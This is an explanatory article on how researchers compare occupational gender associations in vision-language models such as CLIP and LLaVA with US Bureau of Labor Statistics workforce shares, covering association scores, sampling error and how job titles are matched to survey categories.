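# Comparing occupational gender associations in vision-language models with US workforce data

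## What is compared, and why

Vision-language models are AI systems that process images and text together. They are trained largely on captioned images from the web, and learn to associate some occupations with women and others with men. Researchers compare these associations with official US figures on the proportions of women and men in each occupation.

Nursing is an example of how a model's gender associations can differ from workforce data. Women made up about 87% of US nurses in 2025, according to the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave four models pictures of nurses that did not show the person's gender, and made each model choose between "male" and "female". LLaVA answered "male" for 58% of the pictures. The other three models leaned towards "female",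 one of them only slightly.

The 87% is nursing's workforce share, the percentage of people employed in the occupation who are women. Researchers compare this share with an association score, which measures whether a model links the job with women or men, and how strongly. The score is hard to interpret alone, because a link between nursing and women might reflect a fact about hospitals or a prejudice about women. The workforce share at least gives researchers something outside the model to compare it with.

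### Two kinds of model

A contrastive encoder scores how well an image and a text match. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP. One half of it turns the image into a list of numbers, and the other half turns the text into a list of the same length. Both lists are vectors in a shared space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

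Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, which presumably includes all common job titles. In a training batch of N pairs, each image can be matched with each text, giving N² pairings, of which N are real. Each training step adjusts the image and text encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lower it for the N² − N false ones. The batches contained 32,768 pairs, so each had more than a billion false pairings.

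Anyone can turn a trained vision-language encoder into a classifier by writing captions for it. Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) do this with pronouns in *VISOGENDER*, a test set of 690 pictures covering 23 occupations. They score a picture of a doctor against one caption with "his" and another with "her", and count the better match as the model's prediction.

A vision-language assistant takes an image and a question and writes an answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple example, the first version of LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna. A single matrix converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. The language model then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token from the image,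 the question and the text so far. If the prompt requires a one-word answer, "male" or "female", the answer depends largely on which of the two has the higher probability.

Liu and colleagues trained this assembly in two stages. The first used 595,000 captioned images and changed only the matrix. The second used 158,000 examples of instructions with answers and changed both the matrix and the language model. Neither stage changed the image encoder. Text-only OpenAI models, including GPT-4, wrote the instruction examples from captions and lists of object positions.

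*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) still describes an encoder, a connector and a language model as the usual design. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, attributes most of LLaVA's behaviour to its instruction training rather than its architecture. This is one reason to look at the training data when asking where a gender association comes from.

### How a job picks up a gender

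If most web pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, training pulls the text "nurse" towards those pictures. The pictures share scrubs and hospital wards, but also the appearance of the people in them, and the training objective doesn't distinguish relevant features, such as the ward, from incidental ones, such as the person's gender. The word therefore ends up closer to pictures of women than to pictures of men, even though no one labelled nursing as a woman's job.

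Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested how well the pairing of words with pictures of women or men in training data predicts a model's gender associations. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned web images used to train several CLIP models. For each of some 2,300 social categories, including occupations, the researchers took the pictures whose captions contained the word, kept those showing only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured how much closer a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. The correlation between the two measures was 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures. Across their experiments, a linear fit explained roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias.

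This is a correlation across words, and the researchers did not retrain a model on altered captions to test whether the association would change. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the remaining 30 to 40% comes from indirect links, where a word takes on a gender from other words it often appears with, and from amplification during training. They also found more men than women in the collection as a whole. Of the people their software detected, 42% were men, 35% were women, and the rest were unclear or mixed.

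*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence for the role of data. Among 131 CLIP models, the choice of training dataset predicted bias better than any other factor examined, and architecture made little difference. The tests measured whether models link social groups with pleasant or unpleasant things, not with jobs, so the result applies to occupations only by analogy.

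An assistant such as LLaVA can pick up gender associations from several sources. Its frozen image encoder carries over whatever associations CLIP learned, its language model has already been trained on large amounts of text, and the instruction examples may add more. GPT-4 wrote the answers in those examples without seeing the images, so any "he" that the caption did not supply came from GPT-4.

### Perceived gender and its two categories

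A photograph does not show how the person in it identifies, so studies use perceived gender, which an annotator or a model assigns based on appearance. Hall and colleagues explain that they had no contact with the people in their images and could not know their pronouns. Their annotators relied on facial features, hair, clothing and similar signals, so a label may differ from the person's own identity.

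People who label the gender of someone in an image can be influenced by the same stereotypes a study is trying to measure. In 2015 Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, had three paid annotators label each of the top 100 Google image results for 96 occupations. They had to drop firefighters because most of the pictures showed dark silhouettes in uniform, some annotators marked these "male" anyway, and a majority agreed on only 64% of the images. Software has a similar weakness. When Girrbach and colleagues compared their classifier with human annotators on 648 images, it never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where the humans had chosen "unclear".

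Nearly all of this work sorts people into two gender categories. Hall and colleagues write that they work within a binary system that leaves out transgender, non-binary and gender-diverse people, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues list their binary vocabulary as a limitation. The BLS table also uses two categories, giving the percentage of women and counting everyone else as men. These shared categories make the model and workforce data comparable, but non-binary people appear in neither, so even perfect agreement between the two would not show how the model treats them.

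The official figure is not always based on self-description either. It comes from a household survey, the Current Population Survey, and the item on sex in the *Basic CPS Items Booklet* is marked "Ask only if necessary", so an interviewer can presumably fill in the answer from a name or a voice. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics have interviewed 132 people in four cities to explore whether the survey could ask about gender identity.

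### From word vectors to pictures

In 2015, Kay and colleagues compared pictures from a search engine with BLS figures. The version of this comparison that researchers now apply to models grew out of a study of text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that occur near it. The study used GloVe, an existing set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word, built from 840 billion words of web text without any pictures or employment tables.

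For each occupation word they computed an association score:

score = (average cosine with female words − average cosine with male words) ÷ standard deviation of the cosines with all the gender words

The female words include "woman" and "female", and the male words are their counterparts. In an invented example, "nurse" has an average cosine of 0.32 with the female words and 0.20 with the male words, and the standard deviation is 0.08, so its score is (0.32 − 0.20) ÷ 0.08 = 1.5. The score is positive when an occupation leans towards women and negative when it leans towards men.

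Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations this way and compared the scores with the 2015 BLS percentages of women. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when all the points lie on one rising line, was 0.90. A straight line therefore accounts for about four fifths of the variation between occupations (0.90² = 0.81). A second set of embeddings, from different text, gave similar results.

Other studies of words suggest some caution about the 0.90. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) also used US occupations and found no measurable gender lean in jobs with a near-even split, but in its historical data occupations were on average closer to men. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared 62 British occupations with British statistics and got 0.57, which squares to only 0.32. Both the country and the list of jobs were different, so it is hard to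 tell what weakened the match.

Caliskan and colleagues called for comparisons between language and other modalities, "especially the visual". The same mathematics applies to images, since a cosine can be calculated between any two vectors in the same space. As Ghate and colleagues recount, researchers extended the association test from words to sentences and then to images, and in CLIP a word can be compared directly with a picture. Researchers also kept the comparison with BLS figures. Hall and colleagues matched their occupations to US labour statistics and found some correlation with model bias. For assistants, *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) paired 40 occupations with BLS entries by hand.

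### Three possible findings

If 75% of the workers in an occupation are men, a model that labels about 75% of gender-ambiguous pictures "male" matches the workforce. A model that labels 95% "male" exaggerates the workforce's imbalance, and one that labels 30% "male" departs from the workforce pattern, as LLaVA did in the other direction with nurses.

A correlation between a model's gender associations and workforce data does not rule out stereotyping, because human stereotypes follow the workforce too. When Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs, the estimates tracked the BLS figures closely, with an R² of about 0.72. A model that had learned only popular beliefs would therefore correlate well with the workforce, and so would one that had learned only facts. The correlation does not show where an association came from or what effects it has. Caliskan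 and colleagues described their occupation result as "veridical" and kept the word "stereotyped" for biases that derive from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour.

A match can also result from two errors that offset each other. Kay and colleagues found some evidence that image search results exaggerated each job's majority gender. The results also slightly under-represented women across jobs, so a job with an even split would have about 45% women in its pictures. The two distortions added up in male-dominated jobs but roughly cancelled in female-dominated jobs, where the results were close to the BLS figure.

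Exaggeration may come from the form of the question. About 5% of US firefighters are women. A model with accurate probabilities would still answer "male" every time if it had to answer in one word and always chose the likelier one. All four models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested answered "male" for every picture of a firefighter. From those answers alone, we can't tell whether a model's probabilities are accurate or whether it assigns women a probability of zero.

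Departures from the workforce data are the hardest results to interpret. LLaVA's answer of "male" for nurses goes against the usual stereotype of the job, but it fits a male default, a tendency to answer "male" for any occupation when the image does not show gender. Image details can also change the result. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the internal lean towards women in one model. Training data samples the web, not the labour market, so a model could copy its data faithfully and still miss the workforce share. Matching job titles can also create a gap. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* included "laborer", which is too vague to match any single BLS entry, and used everyone in heavily manual occupations as a stand-in.

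## The workforce share and how job titles are matched to it

The workforce share is a survey estimate, and a researcher has to choose which survey category to match to each job title in a model test. Sampling error can change a share by about one percentage point in a large occupation and by ten in a small one. The choice of category can change it by fifty points. For example, "cleaner" could be matched to maids, 86% of whom are women in the US, or to janitors, 36% of whom are women.

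### How the survey works

The figures come from the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) with a sample of about 60,000 households. Interviewers try to reach a responsible person in each household, and contact the same household for eight monthly interviews over 16 months, according to *Current Population Survey*, a chapter of the BLS handbook of methods. One adult answers for everyone in the home, as the National Center for Education Statistics explains, so many of the job descriptions come from a spouse, a parent or a flatmate.

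The survey's questions concern the week that includes the 12th of the month. They cover civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons. The survey excludes soldiers on active duty, so a test that includes "soldier" has no workforce share to compare with that title. In technical notes from 2004, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as employed if they were temporarily away from their job that week. It classifies anyone with two jobs by the one where they work more hours, so a singer who spends more of the week teaching counts as a teacher.

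The survey counts each worker once, regardless of hours. Part-time workers made up 28.6 million of the 163.5 million people in work in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This matters a little when workforce shares are compared with pictures. If an occupation has 50 women who work 20 hours a week and 50 men who work 40, women's workforce share is 50%, but photographs taken at random moments would show women as only a third of the people working, on average.

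The interviewer asks what kind of work the person does and what their main duties are, and the Census Bureau later assigns an occupation code based on the answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Documentation* distinguishes occupation, the type of work a person does, from industry, the business of their employer. For example, an accountant at a building firm has an accounting occupation but works in the construction industry.

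Table 11 of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex* contains the results for 2025. It has a row for each detailed occupation, with the number of people employed, in thousands, and the percentages who are women, White, Black, Asian and Hispanic. The broader groups that contain these occupations also have rows. For example, "Chief executives" is part of "Management occupations".

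Women were 47.1% of all workers in 2025. They were 33.0% of chief executives, 20.3% of software developers, 59.1% of accountants and auditors, and 79.6% of human resources managers. Table 11 gives these percentages to one decimal place without a margin of error, so the figures for small occupations look more precise than they are.

### Sampling error

A different sample of households would have produced slightly different shares. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives a formula for the size of this error:

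standard error = √[ (α + βy) ÷ y × p × (100 − p) ]

Here p is the percentage of women, y is the number of people in the occupation, and α and β are constants that BLS estimates for each kind of statistic. The result is in percentage points. For an annual average, BLS multiplies the result by another factor, because averaging over several months reduces the error.

BLS keeps most of the constants in a separate spreadsheet, but its worked examples include three sets. The sets for Black employment and part-time work make α + βy negative for any base below about 70 million people, so neither can be used for a single occupation. The set for unemployed men (α = 1050.17, β = 0.00000883) works for small numbers and can serve as a rough substitute.

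Take judges, magistrates and other judicial workers, a category of 57,000 people of whom 50.5% are women:

- α + βy = 1050.17 + 0.50 = 1050.67
- 1050.67 ÷ 57,000 = 0.01843
- 0.01843 × 50.5 × 49.5 = 46.1
- √46.1 = 6.8 percentage points

BLS generally uses 90% confidence intervals, which extend 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here that is 11.2 points, giving a range of 39% to 62%. This calculation treats the annual figure as if it were a single month's, so the true interval is probably narrower. Even an interval half as wide would include 50%, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether most US judges are women. A study that marks a model wrong for leaning male on "judge" is relying on an estimate only half a percentage point above 50%.

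The same calculation for the 3.5 million registered nurses gives a 90% interval of about one percentage point either side of 87.3%. For chief executives, the interval is about two points either side. Most titles in model tests are common jobs with large categories, so sampling error is a minor problem for them.

The formula fails when the share is 0% or 100%. Table 11 lists 0.0% women among 121,000 brickmasons and related workers, and 100.0% among 113,000 skincare specialists. If p is 0 or 100, then p × (100 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, which wrongly implies that the share is exact. The survey shows only that male skincare specialists are too few for the sample to pick up. A ratio or logarithm of the share also cannot be computed for these rows.

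For serious use, researchers should take the constants and the yearly factor from the spreadsheet. Comparisons with newer data will be easier because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes standard errors for data from January 2026 onwards, according to its *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*.

None of this captures mistakes that a larger sample would repeat. The 2018 guide mentions that interviewers got no response from about 10% of eligible homes, and that a person answering for someone else may not know enough. If a teenager says a parent "works at the hospital", the occupation code may be wrong however many households take part.

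### Withheld categories and the missing month

BLS prints a dash instead of a percentage when an occupation has fewer than 50,000 workers. In 2025 this left no percentage for actors, fashion designers, economists, dancers and choreographers, astronomers and physicists, and many others. Floral designers were just below the threshold, with 49,000 workers. Several of these jobs have distinctive clothes or settings, which makes them attractive for a test that uses pictures.

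Where Table 11 omits the percentage of women in an occupation, it still prints the number of workers, which can be used to limit the share for a title that combines several occupations. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* matches the title "designer" to floral, graphic, interior and other designers. The three categories with published shares in 2025 contain 789,000 people, 54.6% of them women. Adding the 49,000 floral designers would give a share between 51.4%, if none of them were women, and 57.3%, if all of them were. Women are the majority either way, so the missing share matters little here. If "florist" is a title of its own, the worker count doesn't narrow the range, and the share could be anything from 0 to 100%.

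The 2025 averages also cover only eleven months, because the federal government shutdown prevented BLS from collecting data for October. BLS warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years, but the effect on most shares is probably small. If women's share of an occupation was 6 points higher in October than its average over the other eleven months, the full-year average would be only 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 points higher. Few occupations are likely to change by 6 points in one month.

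### Choosing a year

*Women in the Labor Force* (2009), a BLS databook, has the equivalent table for 2008. Women's share of all employment was 46.7% then, almost the same as in 2025, but their share of some occupations changed a great deal. It rose from 23.4% to 33.0% among chief executives, from 17.0% to 26.4% among chefs and head cooks, and from 66.3% to 79.6% among human resources managers. Among registered nurses it fell from 91.7% to 87.3%. The 13.3-point rise for human resources managers is very unlikely to be noise, since its standard error is under 4 points with the rough constants used above.

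Some apparent changes in the share of women come from new job categories. Women were 32.6% of "administrative services managers" in 2008 and 69.3% in 2025, a rise of about 37 points. But the older category appears to have included facilities managers, who have a separate row in the 2025 table and are 18.9% women. Combining the two 2025 rows gives 42.5%, a rise of about 10 points. Similarly, "marketing and sales managers" were a single category in 2008, with 42.0% women. The 2025 table splits them into marketing managers (59.4%) and sales managers (33.2%), so a study that uses the title "marketing manager" has no matching 2008 figure.

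The choice of workforce year affects what a gap between model and workforce can mean. A model that labels 23% of ambiguous chief executives as women would match the workforce of 2008 but fall 10 points short of the workforce of 2025. Its training pictures may have accumulated on the web over many years, so part of the 2025 gap could reflect their age. Workforce data from the years when people took or posted the pictures, if known, are better for studying what the model learned from, while the latest data are right for judging how well it describes the people now doing the job. If the two comparisons differ, a study should report both.

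Workforce shares can change enough in two years to affect comparisons between studies. The 40 shares in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* are for 2023, while Marin-Llobet and colleagues use 2025. Between those years, the share for lawyers rose from 39.5% to 42.9%, and the share for writers and authors rose from 53.8% to 66.8%. The share for tailors, dressmakers and sewers fell from 81.4% to 72.8%, but that category has only 60,000 workers, so the fall could be due to chance. For small occupations, an average over several years is safer than a single year's figure. Ranking two models by their agreement with the workforce requires using the same year's figures for both.

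### From a job title to a category

Some job titles in model tests have an obvious counterpart in Table 11, such as "carpenter" and "Carpenters", but many do not. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* took its 40 titles from an earlier test of how language models interpret pronouns, whose creators had no need to follow BLS categories. The paper includes the full matching, with every category used, so readers can check the choices.

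The title "developer" is a fairly easy case. They matched it to two categories, software developers and web developers. In 2025 the first had 2,254,000 workers, 20.3% of them women, and the second had 66,000, 36.8% of them women. To combine the two, count the women and divide by all the workers:

weighted share = (2,254 × 20.3 + 66 × 36.8) ÷ (2,254 + 66) = 20.8%

A plain average of the two percentages is (20.3 + 36.8) ÷ 2 = 28.6%. This counts each web developer about 34 times as heavily as each software developer, and overstates women's share of the combined workforce by nearly 8 points. The weighted figure also changes less when the occupation is defined differently. Adding 381,000 computer programmers, 18.5% of them women, lowers it only to 20.4%.

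Several other job titles are harder to match. For each one, the table below gives the categories the researchers chose, the share they reported for 2023, the share for the same categories in 2025, and the 2025 share under other reasonable readings of the title. Combined figures are weighted by employment.

| Title | Categories chosen | 2023 share | 2025 share | Other readings, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
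| cleaner | maids and housekeeping cleaners | 88.4% | 86.4% | janitors and building cleaners 36.2%; both together 54.9% |
| housekeeper | all building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 42.1% | 41.3% | maids and housekeeping cleaners 86.4% |
| attendant | five kinds of attendant | 43.9% | 45.2% | flight attendants 74.1%; parking attendants 20.7% |
| laborer | everyone in four groups of industries | 22.6% | not in Table 11 | construction laborers 4.7%; hand laborers and movers 24.6% |
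| sheriff | police officers and their supervisors | 13.9% | 16.4% | police officers alone 16.4% |

"Cleaner" is the most serious matching problem because it fits two workforce categories, "maids and housekeeping cleaners" and "janitors and building cleaners". In 2023, women made up 88.4% of the first category and 38.7% of the second, which is the larger, with 2.3 million workers against 1.4 million. The models in the study tended to associate "cleaner" with men, which the researchers called the most notable exception to the general agreement with the workforce. If the models associated the word with janitors, this result agrees with the workforce too.

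The choice for "housekeeper" is hard to defend. The researchers had already matched "cleaner" to "Maids and housekeeping cleaners", and they matched "housekeeper" to the whole group of building and grounds occupations. That group includes pest controllers, tree trimmers and 1.1 million landscaping and groundskeeping workers, of whom 7.9% are women. As a result, the comparison treats housekeeping as a majority-male occupation, though most English speakers would probably picture a housekeeper as female. Using "Maids and housekeeping cleaners" for "housekeeper" would more than double its share of women.

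"Attendant" is a problem because the word hardly names a single occupation. The five categories cover people who work on aircraft, in car parks, at service stations, in places of entertainment and in cafeterias, and their shares range from 15.6% to 74.1%. The weighted average is correct for the five categories combined, but it may not describe the person a model associates with the word. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that the occupation has a female majority if "attendant" means a flight attendant.

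"Laborer" is mismatched in a different way, because its figure comes from Table 18, which sorts workers by industry. The figure covers everyone in agriculture, construction, manufacturing, and transport and utilities, including receptionists, accountants and managers at building firms and factories. Table 11 has two categories with "laborers" in their names, but the researchers used one for "construction worker" and the other for "mover". Combining them would give 14.3% women in 2025. Men are a large majority under every reading, so a model that follows the workforce should lean male whichever figure is used. The choice can change where "laborer" ranks among occupations, and it matters a good deal if the test measures how close the model's percentage is to the workforce figure.

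The word "sheriff" does not appear in Table 11. In most US counties a sheriff is an elected official, and there are too few sheriffs for a household survey to measure. The 2008 table has a reasonable substitute, "Police and sheriff's patrol officers", with 14.7% women. Adding or removing the supervisors makes no visible difference. A title that is difficult to match can therefore still give a reliable comparison, as long as the candidate categories have similar shares.

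A loose match between a title and its category can also go unnoticed. "Teacher" combines seven categories and comes to 73.1% women in 2025, but the share is 97.1% among preschool and kindergarten teachers and 52.3% among college teachers. "Accountant" and "auditor" share a category, as do "ceo" and "chief", so the 40 titles have at most 38 distinct workforce figures. A statistical test that treats them as 40 independent points slightly overstates the evidence.

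### When the job is in the picture

When a study tests a vision-language model, the job title may not be the right thing to match. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* filters out pictures that show a recognisable job, so the occupation appears only as a word in the prompt, and the right workforce category depends on how the model interprets that word. Marin-Llobet and colleagues use a forced-choice prompt that names no occupation, so the model can infer the job only from the picture. The category should then fit what the picture shows, whatever title the researchers gave the image folder.

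The paper lists the BLS share of women for each of its 15 occupations, citing Table 11 for 2025. Thirteen of the figures appear in that table. Most are straightforward, such as 7.0% for pilots and 84.9% for librarians. "Babysitter" uses the figure for childcare workers, 93.2%. "Delivery driver" uses the 7.7% for "Driver/sales workers and truck drivers", a category of 3.6 million people. A picture of someone delivering a parcel or a meal could equally belong to "Couriers and messengers", which is 28.7% women.

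The 49.4% figure for "scientist" is the share of women in all life, physical and social science occupations. This group of 1.9 million people includes many technicians, as well as psychologists, whose largest category is 71.3% women. If the pictures show a person in a laboratory, narrower categories would fit better. Chemists and materials scientists are 31.1% women, biological scientists 47.8% and medical scientists 55.6%. The majority gender therefore depends on the kind of scientist, so a model that answers "male" agrees with the workforce data for chemists but not for medical scientists.

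The other two figures don't match the published share of any suitable category. The paper gives 66.0% for "florist", but BLS withheld the share for floral designers. It gives 98.0% for "makeup artist", but the most likely category, "Other personal appearance workers", has only 31,000 people and no published share. Perhaps the figures come from another year or table. The uncertainty matters little for makeup artists, because the nearest published categories have similar shares, at 92.0% for hairdressers and cosmetologists and 100.0% for skincare specialists.

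The florist figure matters more because it is close to a cut-off. Marin-Llobet and colleagues label an occupation female-stereotyped if more than 70% of its workers are women, male-stereotyped if fewer than 30% are, and neutral otherwise. At 66.0%, "florist" counts as neutral. Even if that number were BLS's own unpublished estimate, the rough formula above gives a 90% interval of about 11 points either side for an occupation of 49,000 people, which extends well past 70%. Waiters and waitresses also count as neutral, at 69.8%, but would have counted as female-stereotyped in 2008, when the share was 73.2%. It is safer to use the percentages than the labels, or at least to check how the results change when borderline occupations are relabelled.

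### A procedure for matching

Researchers can deal with most of these problems by deciding which workforce category each job title matches before they look at the model's answers. Otherwise they may be tempted to search for a better category only when the answers differ from the workforce data, which tends to make the agreement look stronger than it is.

1. For each title, write down what the prompt says or the picture shows, and list every BLS category that fits. Two people can do this separately and compare their lists. Where they disagree, keep both readings.
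2. Publish the matching, including the year, the exact names of the categories, the number of workers in each and the reason for any substitute. Mark titles that share a category, and any share that BLS withheld.
3. Combine categories by counting the women and dividing by all the workers. If one category has no published share, calculate the result with 0% and with 100% women in it. If this leaves too wide a range to be useful, drop the title.
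4. Repeat the whole comparison with each plausible alternative, and report the range of results alongside the main one.

The last step can change a model's score substantially even when its answers stay the same. In an invented example, suppose a model leans male on "developer", "cleaner", "housekeeper", "attendant", "laborer" and "sheriff". With the published matching and 2025 figures, it leans towards the majority gender in every case except "cleaner", so it scores five out of six. If "cleaner" is matched to janitors instead, the score rises to six. If "cleaner" and "housekeeper" are both matched to maids, and "attendant" to flight attendants, the score drops to three.

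If only a few titles are doubtful, a researcher can try every combination of readings. Forty titles with two readings each have about a trillion combinations, so it is more practical to pick a reading at random for each title, calculate the agreement, and repeat this a thousand times. If nearly all the runs give a similar result, the result does not depend much on how the titles were matched. If the runs vary widely, the researcher should name the titles responsible and report the results with and without them.

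## What it means for a model to link an occupation with a gender

Comparing a model with workforce data requires matching job titles to workforce categories and calculating the model's association score. Studies use the term "association score" for several quantities with different units and zero points, so a model can lean towards women for an occupation on one score and towards men on another without contradiction.

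### Five quantities called an association

A researcher can give a contrastive encoder a job phrase, such as "a person who works as a nurse", and measure its average cosine similarity to pictures of women and to pictures of men. The difference between the two averages is the score. A score of zero means that the phrase is equally close to both sets on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the job itself is neutral for the model. If the pictures of men are closer to every phrase, including "a person", even a job that the model doesn't associate with either gender will score as male. Subtracting the score for a neutral phrase removes this shift.

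In a retrieval test, the researcher enters a gender-neutral query, such as "a photo of a carpenter", and counts the women and men among the pictures that the encoder ranks highest. *MASS* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce language bias in image-text matching, assumes that a fair search returns similar numbers of each, so a score of zero means equal numbers.

Whether that is the right zero point depends on the proportion of men and women in the pictures being searched. *MASS* searched COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found about 2.5 times as many men as women in COCO. A random draw from such a collection would be about 71% men, so a search with no gender bias would still look biased towards men.

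Retrieval uses the same cosines as the closeness test but considers only the top-ranked images. If every picture of a woman were 0.01 closer to "nurse" than every picture of a man, all the top results would show women. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of score in 114 analyses of three models and found an average rank correlation of 0.83. The study covered race and gender groups and pleasant or unpleasant content, so the correlation for occupations could differ.

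Some tests vary the gender of the pictured person and check whether the model's answer about the job changes. In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of workers and edited each one to change the person's gender. They then asked the model "What is the person's occupation in this image?" and offered two options, such as chief executive and executive secretary. An occupation's score is the probability that the model chooses it when the picture shows a man, minus the probability when it shows a woman. A score of zero means the edit makes no difference on average.

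*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* uses photographs of different men and women whose jobs are not visible. A typical question is "Could developer be a better match for this individual's skills and abilities?", and the model can answer yes, no or unsure. The score is the average probability of "yes" for men minus the average for women. A model that always chose "unsure" would score close to zero, because its probability of "yes" would be near zero for everyone.

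**Guessed gender.** Marin-Llobet and colleagues show the model gender-ambiguous images and ask, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", requiring a one-word answer. The result is a percentage, so an even split is 50%, and 0% "female" means the model always answered "male". They also ask the question without an image, to measure the model's lean from the text alone. Their open-ended prompt, "Describe what this person is doing", lets the model leave gender out. A model that never mentions gender in its descriptions may still have a lean.

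**Internal activations.** Marin-Llobet and colleagues also score the numbers a model computes between receiving an image and producing an answer, so this score doesn't depend on what the model answers. They convert the vector for each patch of the image into the space the model uses for words, and find the 20 nearest entries in a list of male terms ("man", "father") and female terms ("woman", "mother"). The patch's score is the average over those 20 entries, with each female term counted as +1 and each male term as −1. A patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours would score (14 − 6) ÷ 20 = 0.4.

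The score for the whole picture is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest lean in either direction. It runs from −1 (male) to +1 (female). A score of zero means no detectable lean overall, but it can also result from male-leaning and female-leaning patches cancelling out. Ten pictures without people averaged 0.001, so the method doesn't seem to find a gender lean in scenes without people.

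A positive number means a lean towards women in this internal score and in the word-embedding score of Caliskan and colleagues, but towards men in the two tests that measure a change in the job answer.

### A worked example with faces and phrases

Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of the closeness test in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*. They used 220 photographs of faces, half perceived as male and half as female, cropped to remove most of the background. Their abstract describes 150 short statements about work and activities, in six categories including domestic labour and technical labour. But a table in the paper lists 320 statements, 200 of them occupations, so it is unclear how many they used.

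They put each statement into several neutral templates, including "A person performing {x}" and "An occupation that involves {x}", and averaged the resulting text vectors. They did this with four CLIP-style encoders and calculated:

score = average cosine with male faces − average cosine with female faces

If "nurse" averaged 0.21 with the male faces and 0.24 with the female faces, its score would be −0.03, a lean towards women.

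A different set of faces would give a slightly different score. To estimate how much, the researchers used a bootstrap:

1. Draw 110 faces at random from the male set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some faces appear twice and others not at all. Do the same with the female set.
2. Calculate the score again with these faces.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

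To calculate the interval for a category, the researchers resampled the statements instead of the faces. This interval shows how much the category's average depends on which statements they chose.

Any two groups of faces differ a little, so the average size of the scores, ignoring their signs, is above zero even when gender plays no role. The label-swap null measures how large the scores would be by chance. It pools all 220 faces, splits them at random into two groups of 110, and recalculates the scores as if one group were male and the other female.

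In all four models, the real groups gave scores about twice as large as the random ones. With ViT-B/32, the scores averaged 0.42 in absolute value for the real groups and 0.21 for the random groups. The lowest ratio of real to random scores was 1.84, for RN101, and the random groups averaged close to 0.20 in every model. The paper doesn't report how often a random split produced a score as large as the real one, so a reader can't work out a significance level.

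The size of these numbers is a more serious problem. Konavoor and colleagues report 1.180 for domestic labour and −0.898 for technical labour. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses CLIP to rate image captions, found no negative cosines between images and texts with ViT-B/32, one of the four encoders here. A footnote from that work, quoted in *Faster Diffusion* (2023), puts the usual range at roughly 0 to 0.4. Two averages in that range can't differ by more than 0.4, and the difference should be far smaller for two sets of cropped faces.

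Perhaps they rescaled the scores without mentioning it. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, divide the difference by the standard deviation of the cosines, which gives larger numbers. But on that scale, random groups of 110 faces should differ by about 0.11 on average, and the paper reports about 0.20, so standardising alone doesn't explain the results.

The category results have other faults. Five of the six confidence intervals don't contain their own scores. The interval for technical labour, for instance, runs from −0.012 to 0.080, although the score is −0.898. The interval for domestic labour has a lower end (0.097) above its upper end (0.080), which is impossible. The table also seems to combine figures from different models, since the paper elsewhere gives the domestic score for ViT-B/32 and the technical score for ViT-L/14.

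The directions of the category scores are also surprising. Domestic labour, which includes "childcare provider", scores as male, and technical labour, which includes "mechanical engineer", as female. The most strongly gendered statements show the opposite pattern. ViT-B/32 links firefighter, carpenter and truck driver with men, and nurse, teacher and caregiver with women. ViT-L/14 has "engineer" among its most male statements, even though technical labour is its most female category. The category scores are not reliable enough to use, though the method is worth copying.

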